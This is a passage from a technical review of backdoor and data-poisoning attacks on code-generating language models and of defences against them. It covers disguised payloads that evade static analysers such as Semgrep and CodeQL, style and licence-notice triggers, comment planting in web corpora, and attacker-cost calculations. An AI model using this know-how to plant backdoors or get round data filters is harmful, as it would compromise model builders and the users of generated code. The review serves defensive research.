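Running the program would expose the disguised payload, because it still behaves like the original. A tester could send a Flask page some text containing a script and see whether the script runs in the browser. But many files in a corpus cannot run without other files from their project, particular library versions, or a database. Schuster and colleagues took advantage of this by ensuring that their poisoned files had valid syntax but not that the programs worked. They argue that a defender has no effective way to check whether a training file runs correctly. Discarding every file that fails to run would also remove a lot of genuine code.

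Defenders may be able to exploit the attack's need for repetition. A model learns the payload because many poisoned files contain it, and each CodeBreaker attack used the same disguised version in all of them. Anyone who finds one poisoned file can write a pattern rule for its payload and search the corpus for the rest. An attacker could use many disguises instead, but the model would be trained on fewer examples of each.

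### Word pairs instead of a fixed gap

TrojanPuzzle works only if the missing word already appears in the victim's file. Aghakhani and colleagues found a suitable word in 98% of the relevant Flask files but in only 37% of the relevant database files. The Karlsruhe team removed this requirement. Its poisoned files train the model on a consistent relation between pairs of words, and the model applies that relation to a pair that was not in those files. The attacker can then link almost any trigger to almost any payload. As the trigger, the team used a line from a licence notice that appeared in 0.13% of the training files, so that the backdoor would affect only projects with that notice.

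The researchers tested three sizes of CodeGen, an open family of code models, and poisoned 2% of the fine-tuning data. The table shows how often at least one of ten suggestions contained the payload. The rates in brackets are for the same prompts without the trigger.

| Payload | 350 million parameters | 2 billion | 6 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchecked file sending | 86% (22%) | 95% (23%) | 93% (15%) |
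| ECB encryption | 79% (21%) | 83% (31%) | 41% (45%) |
| Unsafe loading of data files | 79% (30%) | 38% (15%) | 38% (11%) |
| Unverified security certificates | 43% (21%) | 46% (24%) | 57% (41%) |
| Unsafe Flask template call | 10% (5%) | 5% (3%) | 0% (0%) |
| Too few password-hashing rounds | 8% (5%) | 11% (4%) | 2% (5%) |

The attack worked very well for file sending but essentially failed for the Flask template call, which the team again attributes to the payload's rarity. The ECB payload worked on the two smaller models but not on the largest. An attacker who doesn't know which model will train on the files couldn't rely on this method for most of the payloads.

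Semgrep flagged none of the poisoned files for the disguised payloads. It flagged 80 files in each of two tests, but all were copies of a file that already contained a fault. Semgrep's rules match particular functions and values, and the poisoned files contain other words in their place.

The replacement words in this disguise often produce a function or variable that does not exist, an error Python normally reports only when the program reaches that line. A builder could look for these errors by comparing each call with a list of the library's real functions. But Zhang and colleagues found that genuine files in The Stack fail such checks too. On its own, the check would delete far more harmless files than poisoned ones.

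#### Defences tested in 2025

Besides static analysis and the removal of near-duplicates, the Karlsruhe team tested three defences. One removed the 2% of files with the highest perplexity, on the theory that random words should make a file harder for a clean model to predict. It caught at most 3.2% of the poison, scarcely better than deleting files at random, because a few odd words make little difference to the perplexity of a file with hundreds or thousands of words.

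Spectral signatures, one of the methods that Schuster and colleagues had tried, did much better this time. The method ranks files by how unusual their representations are in the poisoned model. For the attacks in the table, removing 2% of the data caught between 58% and 66% of the poisoned files, and removing about 3% caught 80%. But for the attack involving unsafe loading of data files, catching every poisoned file meant removing 85% of the training set.

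These results are encouraging, but they depend on a poison rate of 2%. If 250 files in a corpus of 10 million were poisoned, removing 3% would delete 300,000 files to catch at most 250. The poison might also stand out less when it is so rare. The builder would have to train one model on the poisoned data and then another on the cleaned data, which would be very expensive for a large model.

The most effective defence was fine-pruning, which switches off the neurons that are least active on clean code and then trains the model on more clean code. It cut the file-sending attack's success rate from 86% to 22%, about the same as without the trigger, without damaging the model's general ability. In an earlier test by Aghakhani and colleagues, fine-pruning only reduced the success rates of the plain attack and Covert to a little over 50%. The Karlsruhe team used far more clean data, 3 gigabytes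 compared with 10,000 files, which may explain the difference.

Fine-pruning requires a source of clean data. When Aghakhani and colleagues put ten poisoned files among the 10,000 clean ones, three passes of fine-pruning did nothing to reduce the attacks. A builder with 3 gigabytes of code known to be clean could have used it for fine-tuning from the start, since the Karlsruhe team's original training set was about the same size.

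### Coding style as a trigger

*Poison with Style* hides the trigger instead of the payload. Many programmers use formatters, which automatically arrange code according to a set of conventions. The poisoned model writes vulnerable code when the programmer's file follows a particular formatter's style, and otherwise mostly behaves normally. The trigger is spread across the whole file, so a defender has no phrase to search for.

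After poisoning, the largest code model tested, with 32 billion parameters, was given prompts based on real Python files related to cross-site scripting. It wrote vulnerable code for 95% of prompts in the trigger style and 10% of prompts without it. Before poisoning, both figures were about 1% or less. In a separate test, instructions to write secure code made almost no difference.

However, this attack targets the model rather than a public corpus. The attacker takes a finished model, fine-tunes it in two stages and publishes it under a reassuring description. The method isn't designed to get past a filter on training data. The researchers used CodeQL to decide which examples were vulnerable, so a builder who ran the same CodeQL rules on the complete programs would find the payloads. The choice of analyser matters a great deal. Meta's CodeShield caught about 74% of the vulnerable output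 for one type of flaw and none for three others.

The researchers first tried mixing their poisoned examples with about 100,000 ordinary files in a single training run, which is closer to what an outside attacker could achieve by planting files. The backdoor did not appear, although roughly 8% of the examples in one of these attempts were poisoned. The researchers blame the large share of ordinary files. But the trained model scored almost the same as the original on every test, with and without the trigger, so the training may have had little effect of any kind. The result is weak evidence that clean data dilutes a backdoor.

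In another test, the team used CodeQL to scan 6 million files from The Stack and fine-tuned a model on the vulnerable ones. The share of vulnerable output rose from 3.4% to 38.2% for poor input checking, but only from 0.5% to 2.3% for cross-site scripting. The team could not find enough examples of a third type of flaw to train on. Accidental flaws can therefore make a model produce more vulnerable code, but they are too varied to do this for most types of flaw as reliably as examples written for the purpose.

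If someone planted files that used style as a trigger, a builder could run a single formatter over the whole corpus before training. The clean and poisoned files would then have the same style, so the model could not learn to tell them apart that way. The builder would not have to delete anything, though the model would see less variety in formatting. Any vulnerable code would remain in the corpus and could still have some effect, but that effect would no longer be tied to a particular group of programmers.

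### What the success rates leave out

These experiments show that an attacker can evade a particular filter or that a model can learn a particular payload, but not how often a model pretrained on public code would end up with a backdoor. Four of the five studies poisoned the fine-tuning data instead of the pretraining data. The fifth, by Schuster and colleagues, poisoned the main training run, but its models were tiny by current standards and were trained on only 2,800 repositories.

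The researchers also chose how much poison to use. Aghakhani and colleagues and the CodeBreaker team poisoned 0.2% of files, and the Karlsruhe team mostly poisoned 2%. In a corpus of 10 million files, that would be 20,000 and 200,000 files. An attacker might need far fewer, since tripling the clean data hardly affected the file-sending attack, but that test went only as far as 240,000 files. Too little poison can also make an attack fail. When the Karlsruhe team repeated TrojanPuzzle's copying method on the file-sending payload with 0.2% poison, adding the trigger made no difference, but with 1% the attack worked on 83% of prompts.

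Some tests also placed the trigger where it would work best. The Karlsruhe team's models could process only 2,048 tokens at a time, so a licence notice at the top of a long file would often have been out of range. The team therefore inserted the notice within 150 lines of where the model would make its suggestion. Newer models can process much longer files, so this placement matters less, but none of the work described here repeats the experiment on one. A direct measurement would require planting disguised payloads in a pretraining corpus, applying the builder's real filters, and testing the assistant after post-training.

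## How well static analysers clean a training set

An attacker does not need to disguise a flaw that static analysers would miss. Several recent tests measure how often analysers miss flaws in code that was not written to evade them, and a few experiments measure how deleting flagged code changes the trained model.

### Tests against human labels

In *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, Firouzi and Ghafari (2026) used 1,080 Python programs that GPT-4o had written, ten for each of 108 tasks. Each task tests for one weakness. One reviewer read every program, and a second independently read one per task. They judged only whether the target weakness was present, and they agreed almost every time. They labelled 39% of the programs vulnerable.

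Semgrep classified 60% of the programs as secure, close to the 61% that humans labelled secure, but its verdict matched the human label for only 65% of the programs. CodeQL's verdict matched for 61%, no better than classifying every program as secure.

The table shows recall and precision (the share of flagged programs that are vulnerable). The false-positive rates are calculated from the other figures.

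| Flagged by | Recall | Precision | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 34% | 67% | about 11% |
| Semgrep | 54% | 52% | about 32% |
| Both | 30% | 76% | about 6% |

These numbers give match rates of about 68% for CodeQL and 63% for Semgrep, whereas the paper reports 61% and 65%. Some of the false positives may be real flaws of a kind the reviewers were not looking for. Even so, both tools missed a large share of the vulnerable programs.

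Running the code can reveal some of what analysers miss. Pourleyli, Urmi and Melo (2026), in *Beyond Static Guarantees*, started with 1,355 Python samples from three security datasets, of which 654 passed both Bandit and Semgrep. A small language model, GPT-5.4-nano, looked for flaws in those 654 samples and tried to exploit them in isolated containers. It fully or partly confirmed an exploit in 95 (14.5%). Some kinds of flaw that it often confirmed were flagged by neither analyser, including weak password hashing, which Schuster and colleagues used as one of their payloads.

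The 14.5% is not an estimate for ordinary code on GitHub, because much of the code in these datasets is deliberately insecure. The same model proposed the flaws and judged the exploits, so it may have confirmed some of its own mistakes. It may also have missed flaws, because it ran only the files it had already flagged as suspect.

### Why recall ranges from 4% to 94%

An analyser's recall depends heavily on which flaws the test contains. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, 2026) tested Semgrep and Bandit on Python programs that three language models wrote for three benchmarks. It compared the analysers' warnings with a separate security check, counting only programs that worked. The table gives the results for the strongest model, DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, with false-positive rates calculated from the published figures.

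| Benchmark | Working programs | Insecure | Flagged | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecEvalPlus | 347 | 62.0% | 3.5% | 4.2% | 2% |
| BaxBench | 166 | 41.0% | 34.3% | 32.4% | 36% |
| RiskyPy | 211 | 45.5% | 89.6% | 93.8% | 86% |

Across all three models, the analysers caught 4.2–5.6% of the insecure programs on SecEvalPlus and 80–93.8% on RiskyPy. Most of this gap comes from how the benchmarks were built. RiskyPy includes a task only if Bandit or Semgrep flagged a test model's solution to it, so high recall is almost guaranteed. Even so, the analysers missed 6–20% of the insecure programs that other models wrote for the same tasks.

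SecEvalPlus instead covers 25 common and dangerous weaknesses, whether or not an analyser has a rule for them, and runs security tests on each program. Many of these weaknesses have no recognisable pattern in the code. *SPLASH* (2026) explains that analysers are good at finding dangerous code, but their rules often have nothing to match when a check is missing. For example, a Flask page might let any visitor delete an account because the programmer forgot to check who is logged in, even though every line on the page looks harmless. The unsafe template call is much easier to find, so an attacker who can choose the flaw would do better to leave out a check.

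The analysers' high recall on RiskyPy is also less useful than it looks, because they flagged 86% of the secure programs too. That rate is uncertain, since a language model judged which programs were secure, and two experts who labelled 50 of the programs agreed on only 33. On BaxBench, the most common warning was about a network setting that the task required.

Recall on real projects seems to fall between these extremes. According to *QLCoder* (2025), CodeQL's standard queries found 20% of 130 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities. A corpus builder would struggle to find the figures needed to predict how well most other tools would work as filters. *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (2026), a survey of 246 analysers, found only 39 papers that reported recall and nine that reported a false-positive rate.

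### Telling vulnerable code from fixed code

If an attacker changes a few lines of a real file, a filter has to tell the altered version from the original. Security fixes provide a similar test in reverse. For *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code* (2026), Tang, Zhang and Cai collected 20,000 snapshots from 1,116 C and C++ projects, half with a known vulnerability and half taken after a fix. They ran one version of Semgrep and several releases each of CodeQL and Infer, which analyses code as it compiles.

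They counted the warnings in the files that each fix had changed and calculated the AUROC, the probability that a random vulnerable snapshot has more warnings than a random fixed one, counting ties as half. A perfect detector scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. All seven set-ups scored between 0.495 and 0.526. Newer releases of CodeQL flagged more of the vulnerable code, but their false-positive rate rose almost as much.

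This scoring method favours the analysers, because it counts a warning even if it is unrelated to the vulnerability. It is suitable for measuring filtering, since a warning about the wrong line would still get a poisoned file deleted. But flaws in C and C++ often involve subtle memory errors, so the result may not apply to a swapped function call in Python.

### Poison without a special trigger

Improta (2024) proposed that kind of swap in *Poisoning Programs by Un-Repairing Code*. The attacker takes training examples that pair a description with safe code and replaces the code with a vulnerable version that does the same job, leaving the description unchanged. In one example, a C function that reads a limited amount of input becomes one that reads any amount, which can overflow the program's memory. As in the Flask example, an ordinary request is enough to activate the attack.

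*Vulnerabilities in AI Code Generators* (Cotroneo, Improta and colleagues, 2023) tested the attack on three small models by poisoning 20 examples, or 2.9% of a fine-tuning set. The two pretrained models then wrote vulnerable code for 12–41% of the relevant prompts, depending on the model and the type of flaw. They had written none before the attack. With 40 poisoned examples, the highest rate was about 81%. These rates are approximate because each comes from only 33 or 34 prompts.

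Improta later tested three ways of finding such poison in *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (2025). The training set had 1,200 examples, and the poison rate rose from 0% to 20% in steps of 60 examples. Improta scanned the code directly with Semgrep, and applied spectral signatures and a related method, activation clustering, to poisoned versions of three older code models, CodeBERT, CodeT5+ and AST-T5.

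| Detector | Recall, 5% poison | Precision, 5% poison | Recall, 20% poison | Precision, 20% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semgrep | 58% | 30% | 62% | 80% |
| Spectral signatures, CodeT5+ | 28% | 14% | 25% | 50% |
| Spectral signatures, AST-T5 | 8% | 7% | 12% | 25% |
| Spectral signatures, CodeBERT | 10% | 5% | 2% | 3% |

Activation clustering, which sorts examples into two groups by the neurons they activate, was also unreliable. Its best F1 score was 0.40, compared with Semgrep's 0.70, and one version misclassified 61% of the examples in a clean set. Spectral signatures had caught most of the poison in some of the Karlsruhe tests. Improta attributes the poor results here to the lack of an explicit trigger, which would have given the poisoned examples something in common.

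Semgrep was the best of the three, and it didn't require training a model first. But its recall hardly changed, so its precision rose from 30% to 80% mostly because there was more poison to find. The test may also have favoured it, because part of the dataset came from examples in the documentation of other analysers, which tend to show flaws that analysers can recognise.

In the clean set, Semgrep wrongly flagged 91 of the 1,200 examples (7.6%). After poisoned versions replaced 240 of them, it wrongly flagged 38 of the remaining 960 (4%). It had therefore wrongly flagged 53 of the 240 safe originals (22%). Semgrep is much more likely to wrongly flag safe code that does something security-related than other safe code.

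Improta did not retrain the models after filtering. At a poison rate of 5%, Semgrep would have left 25 of the 60 poisoned examples in the training set. In the 2023 experiment, 20 were enough to make the attack work, so a model trained on the filtered set would probably still have been poisoned.

### Training on cleaned data

The largest experiment on cleaning and retraining looked at accidental flaws. *Quality In, Quality Out* (Improta, Tufano and colleagues, 2025) used 686 Semgrep rules to scan 4.4 million Python functions from the first version of The Stack. The rules covered security and general problems such as code that does nothing. Semgrep flagged 4.98% of the functions, and another 0.84% had invalid syntax.

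The team fine-tuned one copy of the 1.3-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Coder on all the functions and another on the 94% that remained after cleaning. Each copy then generated code for the same 551,641 functions.

| Result | Full data | Cleaned data |
|---|---|---|
| Functions with a flaw | 5.85% | 2.16% |
| Functions with invalid syntax | 7.13% | 6.68% |
| Total flaws | 73,251 | 22,466 |
| Security flaws (approximate) | 5,000 | 2,800 |
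| HumanEval problems solved at first try | 51% | 50% |

Cleaning cut the total number of flaws by 69% without a measurable loss of ability, since the one-point difference on HumanEval is well within chance variation. Security flaws fell by only about 45%. When one prompt asked for a hash of a vehicle listing's ID, the first model used MD5, an outdated hash function, and the second used SHA-256, which is still considered secure.

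The main weakness is that Semgrep both cleaned the data and scored the output, so the experiment can't show whether flaws that Semgrep misses also became rarer. Lunghi and colleagues showed how misleading this overlap can be in a study that used analysers' warnings to guide models as they wrote code. On RiskyPy, the share of working programs with no warnings rose significantly in all 12 comparisons, but a separate security check confirmed a significant improvement in only two. The bias may be smaller in the cleaning experiment, because the model never received warnings to work around.

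DeepSeek-Coder had also been pretrained on 2 trillion tokens that the team did not clean. Cleaning the pretraining data might have a larger effect, or a smaller one if later training matters more.

Two related experiments also suggest that cleaning the training data improves a model's code, but they add little evidence about security. In *Taught by the Flawed*, Xia and Alalfi (2025) used Bandit to remove 6% of 113,811 Python functions and fine-tuned a small model, CodeT5, with and without them. They tested only five prompts, and most of the output didn't work. The only informative prompt was for a database search, where only the model trained on the cleaned data avoided building the query unsafely. *Clean Code, Better Models* (2025) found that fine-tuning three models on a cleaned dataset instead of the original reduced "code smells" (signs of poor design) by 61–83%.

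These experiments show that removing a common bad coding practice from the training data makes a model repeat it less often, but none of them included planted code. A backdoor is harder to remove, because a few hundred examples that the filter misses may be enough to preserve it.

### Finding 250 files in a billion

Suppose that the earlier corpus with 250 poisoned files had a billion files instead of 10 million, and that the filter still had 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. The share of flagged files that are poisoned is:

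poisoned share = R × n / (R × n + F × (N − n))

Here R is the recall, F the false-positive rate, n the number of poisoned files and N the size of the corpus. In a corpus of one billion files, the filter still catches 225 of the 250 poisoned files, but it also flags 1% of the clean files, or about 10 million. Only about one flagged file in 44,000 is poisoned, compared with one in 445 in the previous example.

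A recall of 90% is also better than most of the measured figures. The table repeats the calculation with results from the tests above.

| Filter | Recall | False-positive rate | Poisoned files caught | Files flagged | Poisoned share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed | 90% | 1% | 225 | 10 million | 1 in 44,000 |
| Semgrep, poison test | 58% | 7.6% | 145 | 76 million | 1 in 520,000 |
| CodeQL, GPT-4o programs | 34% | 11% | 85 | 110 million | 1 in 1.3 million |
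| Semgrep, GPT-4o programs | 54% | 32% | 135 | 320 million | 1 in 2.4 million |

The last three rows probably overstate the number of false alarms, because the tests contained an unusual amount of security-related code. Semgrep's security rules flagged only about 1% of the 4.4 million functions from The Stack, the same as the assumed rate. The rate per file would be higher, though, because a file usually contains several functions.

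Some of the code in that 1% really is vulnerable. It would be a false lead for someone trying to catch an attacker, but deleting it could still improve the model.

### Review by people or automatic deletion

People could not review 10 million flagged files. At one minute per file, the review would take one person about 167,000 hours, or more than 80 years of full-time work. The reviewer would see a poisoned file about once every four and a half months, and could easily miss it after so many false alarms.

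Reviewers also disagree about what counts as a flaw. The two experts who agreed on only 33 of 50 programs had seven and eight years of experience, and they disagreed mostly because one was stricter. Firouzi and Ghafari's reviewers agreed far more often, probably because they knew which weakness to look for.

Requiring two analysers to agree removes fewer false alarms than it would if their mistakes were independent, because they tend to wrongly flag the same code. On the GPT-4o programs, independent mistakes would lead CodeQL and Semgrep to wrongly flag the same secure programs about 3.5% of the time (11% of 32%), but they do so about 6% of the time. Semgrep and Bandit also share rules for some common patterns.

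A very narrow rule makes manual review practical. If the unsafe Flask call is as rare as Yan and colleagues found, a billion Python files would contain about 23,000 copies, which a small team could check in a few months. But the builder would need a separate rule for every payload.

For broader rules, the builder has to delete flagged files automatically. Losing 10 million files out of a billion, or 1%, is probably acceptable, since Improta and colleagues removed almost 6% of their functions without a measurable loss in the model's ability. BigCode lost far more, 69% of its data, with a threshold of five stars.

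Semgrep's false alarms were concentrated in safe code for security-related tasks, so the 1% of files deleted would include a disproportionate amount of the code that teaches a model to do those tasks the right way. Suppose a corpus has 10,000 clean Flask files and 250 poisoned ones, and the filter deletes 22% of the clean files and 58% of the poisoned ones. That leaves 7,800 clean and 105 poisoned files, so the poisoned share falls from 2.4% to 1.3%. The filter still helps, but it cuts the poisoned share by less than half even though it catches 58% of the poisoned files. If it flagged clean and poisoned files equally often, as Tang and colleagues' results suggest can happen with C and C++, the share would not change.

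### The computing cost

A tool that matches patterns can scan each file separately, which makes it fast enough for a large corpus. If a scan takes a tenth of a second, 1,000 processors could get through a billion files in about 28 hours. Bandit and Semgrep work this way, although Bandit requires valid syntax. Xia and Alalfi ran Bandit on single functions.

Whole-program analysis follows data between files, so it can find flaws that are not visible in a single file. But it needs those other files, and for languages such as C and Java it often has to build the project first. In *LLM-CSEC* (2025), CodeQL could analyse only the C and C++ files that compiled. *An Empirical Analysis of CodeQL False Positives and Query Refinements* (2026) used a benchmark of 213 Java vulnerabilities that came with build scripts, but only 167 of the vulnerable versions (78%) built and produced a report. Old code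 is even harder to build. Tang and colleagues cite a study in which only 38% of the change history of 100 Java projects could still be compiled.

Newer releases of CodeQL can analyse C and C++ without a build, but the analysis itself can be slow. In Tang and colleagues' tests, running two of its queries reached a 12-hour limit on some code. They first gave Infer six hours per case, then raised the limit to 40 hours for some cases that had failed. Even at an average of one minute per repository, analysing the 173 million repositories in The Stack v3 would take 1,000 machines about 120 days. Building them would also mean running scripts written by strangers, some of whom distribute malware, so each build would have to be isolated.

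A scan can also fail without anyone noticing. Semgrep reported success on every case Tang and colleagues gave it, but 79% of the cases they examined most closely had parsing errors or timeouts in the logs. A filter that only looks for warnings would pass a file that Semgrep could not read. The builder can avoid this by checking the logs and handling those files separately.

A builder could limit the computation by running pattern rules on every file and whole-program analysis only on repositories that handle passwords, payments or input from strangers. The whole-program analysis would have to come before deduplication and the other filters, because they remove files that the rest of a project depends on.

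## How much filtering raises the cost of an attack

A static analyser is only one step in the pipeline that an attacker's file has to get through. Graf and colleagues measured a full pipeline for web pages with a method they call HalfLife. It estimates the probability that a planted item gets into the training data, and from that, how many items an attacker would have to plant.

### A planted comment in a web corpus

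HalfLife multiplies the chances of placement, capture and survival through the filters. For placement, Graf and colleagues scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl and found comment sections on 3.4% of them. They posted nothing on real websites. Instead, they took archived pages, replaced existing comments with planted ones averaging 37.5 words, and processed the pages with the tools behind Dolma 3, an open corpus of mostly web text. In 71.9% of cases, the planted text was still there after extraction, the step that strips out menus and other clutter. The filters then kept 5.5% of those pages:

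P(included) = 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

That is about 0.13%, although the paper's introduction gives 0.15%.

Three filters, applied in turn, kept 5.5% of the pages. Fixed rules about length, symbols and repetition kept 28.8%, a language filter kept 40.4% of those, and a quality classifier kept 47.1% of what was left. Deduplication made no difference, probably because it compared whole pages, which differed even when the planted comments were alike.

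The filters removed 94.5% of the planted comments, but they also rejected 92.8% of pages with natural comments, so the planted comments' share of the remaining pages fell by only about a quarter. The team had GPT-4.1 revise the planted comments over several rounds using feedback from the filters, but this did not significantly increase survival. One comment claiming that gravity does not exist in Australia scored nearly 300 times the quality threshold for its topic.

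The 5.5% figure also comes from a single pipeline. Zhang and colleagues ran ordinary Common Crawl pages through three others, which kept 15.3%, 8.7% and 0.2%. An attacker would need far more comments to get into a corpus built with the strictest pipeline, but mainly because it discards nearly everything.

HalfLife can also rule out a route of attack, such as buying advertisements. Graf and colleagues examined over a million advertising slots on archived pages and found no text advertisements. About 93% of the slots were empty placeholders, because the advertisement loads only when a browser runs the page's scripts. When they loaded 10,000 pages in a full browser, most advertisements appeared in separate frames, whose contents do not become part of the page's text. The little text that did came from the advertising platforms' own software. The second factor is therefore practically zero, and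 buying more advertisements would not help an attacker.

### From survival to cost

If an attack needs n poisoned documents in the corpus and each attempt succeeds with probability p, the attacker needs on average:

attempts = n / p

By this calculation, an attacker would have to look through about 190,000 web pages to place the 250 documents that produced gibberish. The attacker could skip the 96.6% that have no comment section and would have to post only about 6,300 comments. But finding suitable pages could take longer. In a separate count of 372,883 pages with comment sections, Graf and colleagues found that only 23% let anyone comment without an account. An attacker who used only those would have to look through more than 800,000 pages.

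These figures are averages. With n / p attempts, the attacker has roughly an even chance of getting at least 250 documents through. If each document survives independently, about 11% more attempts would raise that chance to 95%.

In a code corpus, the first factor is close to one. Zhang and colleagues came closest to measuring the third when they tested Poison Fountain and found that 93.6% of the service's code passed the reconstructed StarCoder 2 filters. If a crawler collected every file, an attacker would need to plant about 267 such files for 250 to pass the filters.

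Poison Fountain's code has not been shown to affect a model, so the team also tested files from TrojanPuzzle, an attack that has. Poisoned files passed the filters at most 3.3 percentage points less often than their clean originals. As with the web comments, the filters barely distinguished poisoned files from clean ones. Unlike the web filters, the code filters also keep nearly everything, so they don't raise the number of files an attacker needs.

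This is still only part of a HalfLife measurement, because the team assumed the code was already in public repositories and did not apply a star threshold or licence check. No published study seems to have followed planted files from upload to a finished code corpus. Such a study would also show how many repositories GitHub removes before a crawler arrives.

### What better recall would buy

A filter with recall R misses a share 1 − R of the poisoned files, so the number an attacker has to plant is:

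files planted = n / (1 − R)

The table applies this to two targets, the 250 documents for the gibberish attack and the roughly 500,000 in Hu and colleagues' strongest attack on an agent. The recall figures are assumed for illustration, and the table also assumes that the crawler collects every file.

| Poisoned files needed in the corpus | Planted, no filter | Planted, 90% recall | Planted, 99% recall | Planted, 99.9% recall |
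|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 250 | 2,500 | 25,000 | 250,000 |
| 500,000 | 500,000 | 5 million | 50 million | 500 million |

If the attacker puts ten files in each repository, the smaller attack needs 25,000 repositories even when the filter has 99.9% recall. That is a quarter of the number that Apiiro detected in the cloning campaign. The larger attack needs 500,000 repositories at 90% recall, five times Apiiro's number, and 50 million at 99.9% recall, more than a fifth of all the repositories that Hugging Face crawled for The Stack v3.

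The same filter can therefore be a minor nuisance or a serious obstacle, depending on how many documents the attack needs. Hu and colleagues call for near-perfect recall, which is right for an attack that needs a few hundred documents. But for the attack they demonstrated, 90% recall could be enough to defeat all but the largest campaigns. Nobody knows which of these an attack that teaches a subtle coding flaw would resemble.

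At their measured recall, real tools raise the number of poisoned files an attacker needs by much less than the table suggests. Semgrep caught 58% of the poison in Improta's test, which would raise the number from 250 to about 600. CodeQL caught 34% of the vulnerable programs that GPT-4o wrote, which would raise it to about 380. If the attacker rewrites the payload to pass the analyser, recall falls to nearly zero and the number stays at about 250. Raising recall from 90% to 99% would multiply the number of files needed by ten, but a filter usually gains recall by flagging more harmless files too.

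Removing some of the poison may also barely reduce the attack's success rate. *SafeTune* (2026) tested filtering on models that write hardware designs, the code that describes how a chip's circuits behave. The researchers filtered a poisoned fine-tuning set by the meaning of the prompts and the structure of the code, then trained two models on what was left. The attack success rate fell from 94% to 91% for Qwen2.5-Coder-14B and from 96% to 94% for CodeLlama-13B. Either the filter missed most of the poison, or the part it missed was enough for the attack to work. If an attacker plants more poison than the attack needs, a filter has to remove the excess before the success rate drops much.

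### When layers multiply

A builder can combine several imperfect filters, and the results look impressive on paper. Three filters with 90% recall would together let through 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1% of the poison, so 250 surviving files would require 250,000 planted ones. This holds only if the filters' mistakes are independent. In general, the chance of passing two filters is:

P(passes A and B) = P(passes A) × P(passes B, given that it passed A)

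If filter B misses the same files as filter A, the last term is 1 and the second filter adds nothing.

Firouzi and Ghafari found that CodeQL missed 66% of the vulnerable programs GPT-4o wrote and Semgrep missed 46%. Both tools missed the same program 42% of the time, compared with the 30% expected if their mistakes were independent. At those rates, an attacker would have to plant about 540 files to get 250 past Semgrep alone and about 600 to get 250 past both tools. If the tools' mistakes were independent, getting 250 past both would take about 820 files.

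Filters that examine different things, such as a repository's popularity and a file's code, should be less likely to miss the same attack. But filters that seem unrelated can still share a weakness. Tu and colleagues' deduplication favours starred repositories, so an attacker who bought enough stars could get past both it and a filter that requires a minimum number of stars.

An attacker can also look for one disguise that passes every layer. A newly written file has no near-duplicates, bought stars get its repository over the threshold, and a rewritten payload matches none of the analyser's rules. If all of this works reliably, the attacker again needs to plant about 250 files, however many layers there are. Someone still has to buy the stars and test the disguise, but much of that work and expense is needed only once, not for every file.

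A filter's average recall can hide a kind of attack that it always misses. Suppose a filter catches every file with nine of ten disguises and misses every file with the tenth. Its recall is 90% on a test set with equal numbers of each, but zero against an attacker who uses only the tenth. An attacker who needs 250 files to get through, but doesn't know which disguise works, could plant 250 with each, or 2,500 in total. More filter layers would make it less likely that any of the ten disguises passes them all, but if one does, the attacker needs no more files than before. Builders should therefore measure recall separately for each kind of attack, including attacks designed against the whole pipeline.

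Attackers would find it harder to disguise their text to pass a check that depends on private rules or on records they cannot change. For web pages, Graf and colleagues suggest comparing snapshots from different crawls and treating newly added comments as riskier. They also suggest removing comment sections before filtering, which would bring the second factor close to zero, as it already is for advertisements. A code corpus has no equivalent section to remove, because the attacker's text is the repository itself.

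### Rewriting documents

Another defence is to rewrite documents rather than filter them. Some developers already use language models to rephrase web pages in clearer prose before pretraining. To test whether this removes poison, Graf and colleagues planted four kinds of text in pages that had passed all the filters. They then had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase each page in the style of Wikipedia, one short passage at a time.

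| Planted text | Survived rewriting |
|---|---|
| Trigger followed by random characters | 1.2% |
| Trigger followed by a repeated instruction | 1.0% |
| Jailbreak, trigger only | 6.7% |
| Jailbreak, harmful answer only | 70.0% |
| False or biased claim that one company or product is better | 65.3% |

Rewriting is equivalent to a filter with almost 99% recall against gibberish. An attacker would have to get about 21,000 poisoned gibberish documents to the rewriter for 250 to survive, compared with about 380 for claims in ordinary prose. The jailbreak falls in between because rewriting usually left the harmful answer but removed the trigger meant to activate it.

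Hu and colleagues' declarations are also written in ordinary prose, so they resemble the claims more than the gibberish. A paraphrase could easily preserve their meaning, and a careful one would copy the command exactly, though nobody has tested this yet.

In *Be Kind, Rewrite*, Halloran and Bhatt (2026) measured how rewriting training data affects the trained model. They fine-tuned four models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters on data containing five kinds of backdoor, each of which made a model comply with harmful requests after a trigger. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded 74.6% of the time on average. Paraphrasing the data before training reduced this to 41.0%. Their own method, which also shows the rewriter similar harmless examples to imitate, reduced it to 30.7%.

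In Halloran and Bhatt's timing test, rewriting the training examples increased the total time for rewriting, training and testing by 38%, from 4.7 to 6.5 minutes. The percentage increase could be larger in pretraining, because they rewrote each example once and trained on it five times, whereas a developer who makes a single pass over a huge corpus trains on each rewritten document only once.

Both studies dealt with ordinary language, and source code is a harder case. A faithful rewrite of a program has to do the same thing as the original, so it could keep the unsafe Flask call while changing the variable names around it. To remove the flaw, the rewriter would have to recognise it, which is already difficult for analysers and reviewing models. Rewriting does allow the builder to keep a file after a false alarm, since the rewriter can replace a suspicious call with a safer one. But it could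 also break working code, and the builder would have to run tests to notice.

### Whether larger models need more poison

The cost formula also depends on n, which could change with model size. Graf and colleagues' experiments with planted preferences, such as for Boeing over Airbus, suggest that larger models retain less of the poison. They measured how often each of five models gave a higher probability to a sentence favouring the attacker's choice than to the same sentence with the names swapped. The table shows the percentage-point increase over a clean model of the same size when poison made up 0.1% of the pretraining tokens.

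| Parameters | Increase before fine-tuning | Increase after fine-tuning | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 | 40% |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 | 14% |

The difference between the two largest models is probably noise, because each score is based on only 20 test comparisons for each of three pairs of competitors. In a more natural format, without labels such as "User" and "Assistant", the effect on these two models almost disappeared.

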